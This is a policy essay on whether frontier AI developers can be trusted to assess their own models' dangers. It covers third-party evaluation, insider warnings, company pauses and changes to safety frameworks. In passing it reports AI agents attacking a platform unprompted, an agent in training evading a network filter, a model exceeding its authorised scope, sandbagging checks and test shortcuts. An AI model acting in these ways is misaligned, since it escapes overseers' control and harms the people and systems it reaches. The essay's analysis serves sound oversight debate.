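# Should AI developers be trusted to assess the dangers of their own systems?

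## The conflict of interest when a developer judges its own system

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Before such a company releases a new model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, or could cause harm that nobody intended, and its leaders use the results to decide whether to release it. This process is called self-assessment, while testing or review by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer is usually called third-party assessment.

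AI developers mostly assess their own systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury said in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

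A developer that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest, because it stands to gain or lose by its verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this conflict "structural". The same company that pursues capability, speed and market share also decides when its product is too risky to sell, so the conflict would remain even if every employee were scrupulous. How much harm it can do depends on how much room for judgment the assessment process leaves.

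### From a test result to a release

Developers' evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold, concentrate on a few severe harms. OpenAI's list, as the news site The Decoder summarised it in 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a further tier of poorly understood risks such as a model copying itself without permission. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They found that company policies fully covered only theft. So a developer already exercises discretion when it decides which harms to look for.

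Whoever runs a test also has discretion over how to set it up and score it. A modern evaluation often gives the model tools and lets it work through a long task inside a "harness", the software that supplies its prompts, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concedes that the harness can determine whether a capability appears at all. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, raised the allowance in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Scoring can also change the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a "time horizon" of roughly 13 hours, meaning that it could complete, at a set reliability, tasks that take a person about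 that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes exploited shortcuts in the tests. Nobody in these cases acted improperly, but the headline figure changed by half or more because of choices that the figure alone doesn't show.

OpenAI uses the word "assessment" for judging how dangerous a test result is, as distinct from running the test. Developers make this judgment using a safety framework, a written policy that sets danger thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. In OpenAI's framework, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. A "Critical" capability could create unprecedented new pathways to severe harm, and the safeguards must already be working during development.

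Someone has to judge whether a score on questions about laboratory protocols amounts to real help for a would-be weapon maker. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are frontier developers, lists errors that reviewers find in such judgments: treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, selecting supportive data, and underestimating attackers' abilities. Developers can also err on the side of caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they had crossed the threshold.

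Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company itself decides whether to release a system. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. These groups must judge whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, but developers have no common standard for that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this inconsistency as an unsolved problem.

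A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and its conclusions about risk. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, while Google focuses more on similar documents called model cards. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details about methods, and that some mention outside evaluators without naming them.

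### The developer's stakes

A favourable verdict lets the company sell its model, which brings in revenue, keeps investors confident and helps the company match or overtake its rivals. An unfavourable verdict delays these benefits and adds costs. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Competition can even influence the safety rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressure affects safety teams, who may have to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

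Developers also have reasons to want accurate tests, because wrongly judging a model safe can be expensive. If a model helps someone carry out an attack, its developer may face lawsuits and lose the trust of large customers and governments. The legal bill is hard to predict because the standard of reasonable care for these systems is unsettled, and some insurers refuse to cover AI-related harm. Developers also use new models internally, sometimes before any customer does, so their own staff and networks may be the first exposed to a dangerous model.

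A developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster its system caused. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 1 unit by releasing a model, and that in a disaster it would lose 10 units and everyone else would lose 90. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it should release the model whenever it puts the chance of disaster below 10%. Counting everyone's losses lowers that limit to 1%, though any public benefits from the release would raise it somewhat. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because even a completely honest developer with flawless tests could accept far more risk than the public would.

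Bias in the measurement is a further problem, and it can arise without bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, which had to build safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. What an expert hopes or expects to find can affect what she notices and which evidence she pursues. Publicity also discourages candour. When a company reports a safety incident and is attacked in the press, every developer sees that reporting can do it harm, and a company that tests hard and publishes frankly can end up looking more dangerous than one that barely tests. Business or government customers may reward candour, but only if they can tell it from advertising. Some executives and researchers at these companies do warn in public about the systems they are building, so self-interest does not fully explain how developers behave.

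### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their own systems better than anyone else does. They know what went into a model, which odd behaviours appeared and disappeared during training, and which test questions the model may already have seen. The Frontier Model Forum relies on this point when it concludes that outsiders can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it.

Developers can also test when no outsider is present, which matters because a model may be dangerous long before release, while it is still in training or once employees start to use it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before using Claude Mythos Preview internally. The review included checks for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. An outside body that needs a contract, a security clearance and several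 weeks can't review every version of every model this way.

The test material can also be dangerous, since a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons contains hard questions about them and, worse, the right answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece summarised by UK AISI, argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, except for weapons-related and cyber datasets and techniques that defeat safeguards. A developer also has to protect its trade secrets and, above all, the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy. Each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak.

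Outside experts are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated around the start of 2026 that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 people, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. These outsiders could put only a fraction as much effort into an assessment as the best internal teams did. Their methods vary in quality, and the field has no settled technical standards for comparing one assessor's results with another's. Only the developer can retrain the model or hold it back, no matter who finds a problem, which is one reason to keep the testers close to the engineers.

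I find no one in this debate who wants developers to stop testing, and these are excellent reasons for them to test.

Staff knowledge and the need for secrecy are weaker as reasons to rely on the developer's verdict alone. Outsiders can interview the staff. Secrecy limits what anyone should publish, but financial auditors and penetration testers (specialists whom companies hire to break into their own computers) routinely see confidential material under contract. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers, because a developer that sees the test can train its model to pass. Tools that protect both parties' secrets are immature. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

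The shortage of experts is harder to answer, and money alone won't fix it quickly. Those making each argument may also have a stake in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers, while *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect to do the auditing.

### The parts of independence

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgment about methods and what the results mean, and report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time. An assessor can meet some of these conditions and not others, so readers can conclude very little from the label "independent"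 on a report.

The conflict begins when a developer chooses its own assessor, because it can pick a lenient one, or a rigorous one whose expertise lies elsewhere. Separating the assessor's fee from the verdict does not fully remove the financial pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may still expect future work to depend on pleasing the client. Philanthropy funds some evaluators, but they still need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

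Most evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its replies. Fuller access can include internal documents, staff interviews and versions of the model without safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both parties agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't narrow them in response to an awkward finding. Lack of time limits a review as much as lack of access does. After three weeks of sending prompts, an assessor might truthfully report finding no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks, but that result reflects the limits of the search at least as much as the model's abilities.

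Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns the result. Assessors usually work under confidential contracts, and the developer may have the right to redact specified kinds of information from the report. Some redactions are plainly justified, but it is hard for readers to tell which. METR has shown a partial solution by reading an unredacted Anthropic safety document, after which it could state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The company may also be free to ignore a damning report, even from an assessor that is independent in every other way.

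Evaluators can help design a test without controlling the resources needed to run it. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the computing, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. An evaluator that depends on a developer's servers is in a similar position.

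### How much a favourable verdict should reassure

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a passing assessment should change the probability that a system is safe. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real assessor.

Suppose that 10% of new systems are dangerous, and that an assessor passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 dangerous systems, 20 pass. A system that has passed therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous:

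P(dangerous | pass) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

The pass has cut the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to less than 2.5%. If the assessor instead passes 70% of the dangerous systems and nothing else changes, 70 dangerous systems get through alongside the 855 safe ones. The probability that a passed system is dangerous is then 70 in 925, or about 7.6%, which is most of the original 10%.

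An outsider would struggle to tell these assessors apart by their record. The strict one passes 87.5% of everything it sees and the lenient one 92.5%, and a handful of major releases a year is too few to reveal the difference. Someone who thinks an assessor is equally likely to be strict or lenient has to average the two, which leaves a 5% chance of danger after a pass. The strict assessor's pass therefore gets less credit than it deserves, which weakens the commercial reward for rigour. Brundage and colleagues fear this kind of market, in which careless developers make the same safety claims as careful ones but spend less on safety.

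Motive could push the figure from 20% to 70%, but so could a poor test harness, a small budget, or one week of testing instead of two months. An outsider with no stake in the verdict but only a prompt window to work with might miss as many dangerous systems as a developer that wants to launch, and a well-equipped internal team might miss fewer than either. Evaluators' access and time therefore matter, as well as who selects and pays them.

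A second assessment helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. If the strict assessor examines the systems the lenient one has passed, and their errors are unrelated, the probability falls from 7.6% to about 1.7%. If the strict assessor uses the developer's tests and assumptions and misses the same systems, the probability stays close to 7.6%, regardless of who paid for the work. Kalkar and colleagues see some risk of that already, because the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and shares many of their ideas about where the danger lies.

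## Researchers and executives who warn about what they build

Developers have commercial reasons to call their systems safe, yet some of the people who build those systems say publicly that AI could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks that underlies modern AI, both began to warn about it in 2023. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. Neither had a frontier model to sell, but the loudest warnings in 2026 came from people inside companies that sell them.

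### Three warnings from 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

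Most of them probably risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too, so Anthropic employees who added their names were agreeing with their boss. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said it expected the need for pacing to arrive "at some point in the future". Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may dislike publicity.

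Six weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of ...". Fortune (2026) quoted him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. NDTV reported that he also said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

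Coxon gave up more than the letter's signatories did. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. They were due to vest in early November, shortly before the company's stock-market listing. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low.

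Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar inclinations could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

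Amodei asked every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. If these measures gave alignment researchers "even an extra year or two", he thought, they could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators. Limits on pace would depend on other companies, and Amodei argued that coordinated limits need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support.

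### Testimony, advertising, capture and the careful builder

The most straightforward reading is that these people know the technology best and the public should listen to them. The Next Web took this view of the staff letter, writing that "the names are the story". Coxon's account also suggests that the public hears a softened version of their concerns. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

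People who train models know what those models can do today, but they have less of an advantage in forecasting what a superintelligence would do or whether anyone will build one. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses their fears. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. It did not arrive on that schedule. Companies may also attract people who were already worried. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, so a high level of concern among its staff partly reflects who applied.

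A more cynical view is that the warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports the accusation that Amodei's essay was a ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but chooses to take Amodei at his word. In a similar joke on *Saturday Night Live*, described in The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*, an actor playing Amodei called AI "a tool for building weapons" and urged the audience to tell him to stop.

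Coxon is hard to fit into the view that these warnings are marketing, because he attacked the company whose shares he was giving up. Amodei also worked on AI risk in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. The publicity has also caused problems for AI companies. The Standard cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and Coxon's resignation helped set off calls in Congress for regulation. Such warnings are a risky way to sell software, although they can still advertise a product without being meant to.

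Critics who suspect regulatory capture think the companies want rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous repost, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules written around laboratories with large legal teams would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. China's *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI.

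Anthropic responds that its proposals would leave small companies alone. The Decoder reports that they would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and meet a financial test, such as $500 million in revenue from AI. Anthropic is well above those thresholds, so regulators could block its releases. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for negligence even when they obey the rules. A company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to request these provisions.

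Start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them, as Lawfare notes, and a challenger must cross the threshold to compete. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% from one that earns $50 billion. The rules could therefore protect incumbents even if the people who drafted them acted in good faith. Whether the rules are worth having would still depend on how dangerous the systems are, which can't be determined from the motives of the people proposing them.

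Amodei gives a different explanation of why someone would fear a technology and build it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He says a careful company can develop better safeguards, publish them and pressure its competitors to copy them, making the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice.

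Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages other companies to race as well as to raise their standards. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks bringing every company up to them would not justify the extra speed. Amodei concedes that leading the field accelerates it, and that a company in second place can still influence the others, though less strongly.

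An executive who sincerely believes that the world is safer with his company in the lead has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to keep it there. He would think that holding back a doubtful model endangers the public by letting someone careless take the lead. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha says he believes that Amodei is earnest, but observes that "sincerity and self-interest can share a bunk bed". If Ojha is right, Amodei's sincerity does not remove his conflict of interest in assessing his own company's models, and may make it harder for him to notice.

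### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule applies to warnings as it does to passing grades, and the numbers here are again illustrative. Suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous, and that insiders issue a public warning about 30% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 30 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones attract a warning:

P(dangerous | warning) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 40%

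The warning raises the probability from 10% to 40%, even though most warnings are still false alarms. Now suppose that warnings bring so much publicity that insiders issue them for 30% of safe systems, the same rate as for dangerous ones. Then 30 dangerous systems and 270 safe ones attract a warning, and the probability stays at 10%. A listener learns nothing from the warning, even if some of the people who give it are sincere.

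The marketing and capture objections are therefore claims about how often insiders would warn about a safe system. So is the point that worried people choose to work at AI companies, which involves no dishonesty. In either case, silence is weak evidence of safety. With the original numbers, a system that nobody warns about still has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, because insiders keep quiet about 70% of dangerous systems.

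Warnings, like assessments, count as separate evidence only if their errors are unrelated. A second, independent warning with the same error rates would raise the probability from 40% to 80%, and a third would raise it to about 96%. By the same calculation, the 1,134 signatures would amount to certainty, which is absurd because the signatories work at a handful of companies, read the same research and signed one text that a company had helped to write. Coxon and Hubinger were colleagues, so their errors may be related too.

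A warning is more likely to be sincere if it costs the insider money. Suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous, and that insiders would give up a fortune to warn about 10% of the dangerous systems but only 1% of the safe ones. Such warnings would be rarer than ones that cost nothing, but each would raise the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 53%. Coxon's loss of his shares is good evidence that he means what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

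### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has paused work on its models several times. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks in August it paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. It paused work again after an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

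On 28 September news broke that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, which drew on *The Wall Street Journal*. The next day Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as reported in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

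These pauses are better evidence than an essay, though they differ in value. The August and September training pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI or that it had to explain, so a firm interested only in its reputation might have done the same. OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over its own test results when it could have described the problem as minor and gone ahead. But the public has only the company's word for what those tests found, and cannot tell how many other models OpenAI released after similar results.

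Anthropic's largest financial decision of the autumn, however, was to list on the Nasdaq on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amodei and six co-founders held about 10% between them, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also committed nearly $900 billion to computing, which it will need enormous sales to pay for.

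The listing does not prove that Amodei's warning was false, because someone who believed the careful-builder argument would want money for safety research and for keeping up with rivals. But the listing gives Anthropic's leaders much more to lose from a delay, and public shareholders who may object to one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

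Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of a developer's lead.

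Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented Anthropic's measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

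Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its dangerous stage. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would come much closer, at 12 to 18 months in total. Even that total overstates the added delay, since part of each wait would overlap with testing that the company would do anyway.

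Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. The call for restraint had evidently also promoted the company, though one morning's prices are not evidence of what Amodei intended.

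### Whether a worried company can simply stop

The White House has answered the warnings by telling the companies to act on them. Michael Kratsios, who heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing it to (凤凰网, *白宫反问AI公司*, 2026, citing Business Insider). An unnamed official told Curi that worried companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

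The companies reply that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose that four equally matched developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If one stops, the total falls from 8% to 6% at best, and by less if its customers and researchers move to the other three. The company that stopped loses its business, and the public still faces most of the danger. If all four stop, the danger from them disappears and none falls behind the others. Each may therefore prefer a joint slowdown to the race and still refuse to go first. In an interview reported by Quartz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with only a gas pedal.

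Continuations argues that a joint slowdown would benefit every developer, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do while the cost of racing keeps growing. That would make an agreement easier to imagine, and would give the companies a selfish reason to ask for one. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. The official who spoke to Curi complained that the companies "haven't agreed on anything", but the government controls part of what they would need in order to agree.

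Kratsios is right about smaller steps. The danger of acting before rivals do explains why a company would not close its laboratory, but it is a poor excuse for releasing a model that failed the company's own tests, or for denying outsiders the access they need to check those tests. It also does not rule out every delay. OpenAI shelved a model without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic delayed for six weeks in November, even though it had dropped a written pledge in February to pause if its safeguards fell short.

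### Warnings about the field and verdicts on a product

None of the three warnings was about a particular product. The staff letter was about automated AI development, Coxon's post was mainly about superintelligence, and Amodei wrote about the pace of the whole industry. Hubinger's statements that AI might kill everyone and that present models carried little risk are consistent, but they need different evidence.

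A warning about AI in general applies to every developer, so it doesn't cost Anthropic any particular sale and may even make the company look like the responsible choice. If Anthropic found that the next Claude was too dangerous to release, it alone would lose sales while its rivals kept selling. An executive can therefore be truthful about the industry and still judge their own model too kindly. Their frankness about the industry is not a strong reason to trust their assessment of the model.

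A developer's unfavourable verdict on its own system deserves more trust than a favourable one because it costs the developer money, which is partly why OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is credible. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough, and he wants the law to require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test frontier models, including Anthropic's.

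## Safety rules that companies write and judge themselves

Until a law requires outside testing, the main check on a frontier developer is a safety framework that the developer wrote and can rewrite. Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would keep to their frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when developers change or break these policies.

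### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. For example, a model that could really help someone make biological weapons would need stricter safeguards, and if Anthropic could not build them in time, it would have to stop.

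Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

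Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is fairly modest, and includes keeping Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its close competitors can make a strong safety case and it can't yet match them.

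Two new kinds of document partly replace the pledge. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Staff draft the report and separate internal reviewers criticise it, but the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

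Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if two conditions are met. First, Anthropic must conclude that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Second, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust must decide that the public version of the report omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The terms of the review are good. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but they cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see an almost unredacted report, and they can publicly criticize Anthropic if they protect confidential information. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

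The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken the rules, and some changes have sensible reasons. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed its teams towards frequent testing. It did not need anyone outside the company to accept that reason.

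### The reasons for dropping it

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in Futurism). Anthropic (2026) added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to build the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

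The thresholds had also proved much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

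Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave as a reason for the change that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

To illustrate how this pressure can work, suppose a developer would lose 300 units by wrongly declaring a dangerous model below the threshold. If declaring the threshold crossed means losing 30 units to extra safeguards, the developer should declare it whenever it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 10%. If the declaration instead means a pause that loses it 240 units, the chance has to be above 80%. The same ambiguous test results could therefore lead to precautions when the rule requires safeguards and to a release when it requires a pause, even if everyone read the results honestly.

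Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, and later described their cost as reasonable. Before it reached the levels at which compliance might have been ruinous, it dropped its pledge to pause.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They expect much less reaction to a Risk Report in which the company admits to unacceptable danger but defends the release anyway. They also note that, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of safety staffing or board approval before releasing any model above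 a certain capability.

Competition explains why Anthropic would not promise to stop unless its competitors did too, but it does not explain why its chief executive has the final word on most Risk Reports. Anthropic says it cannot yet require more outside review because no well-established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to create them.

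California now requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before that requirement took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher objects that this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's detailed promises remain voluntary and California can enforce only vague ones. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner document would probably pass the company.

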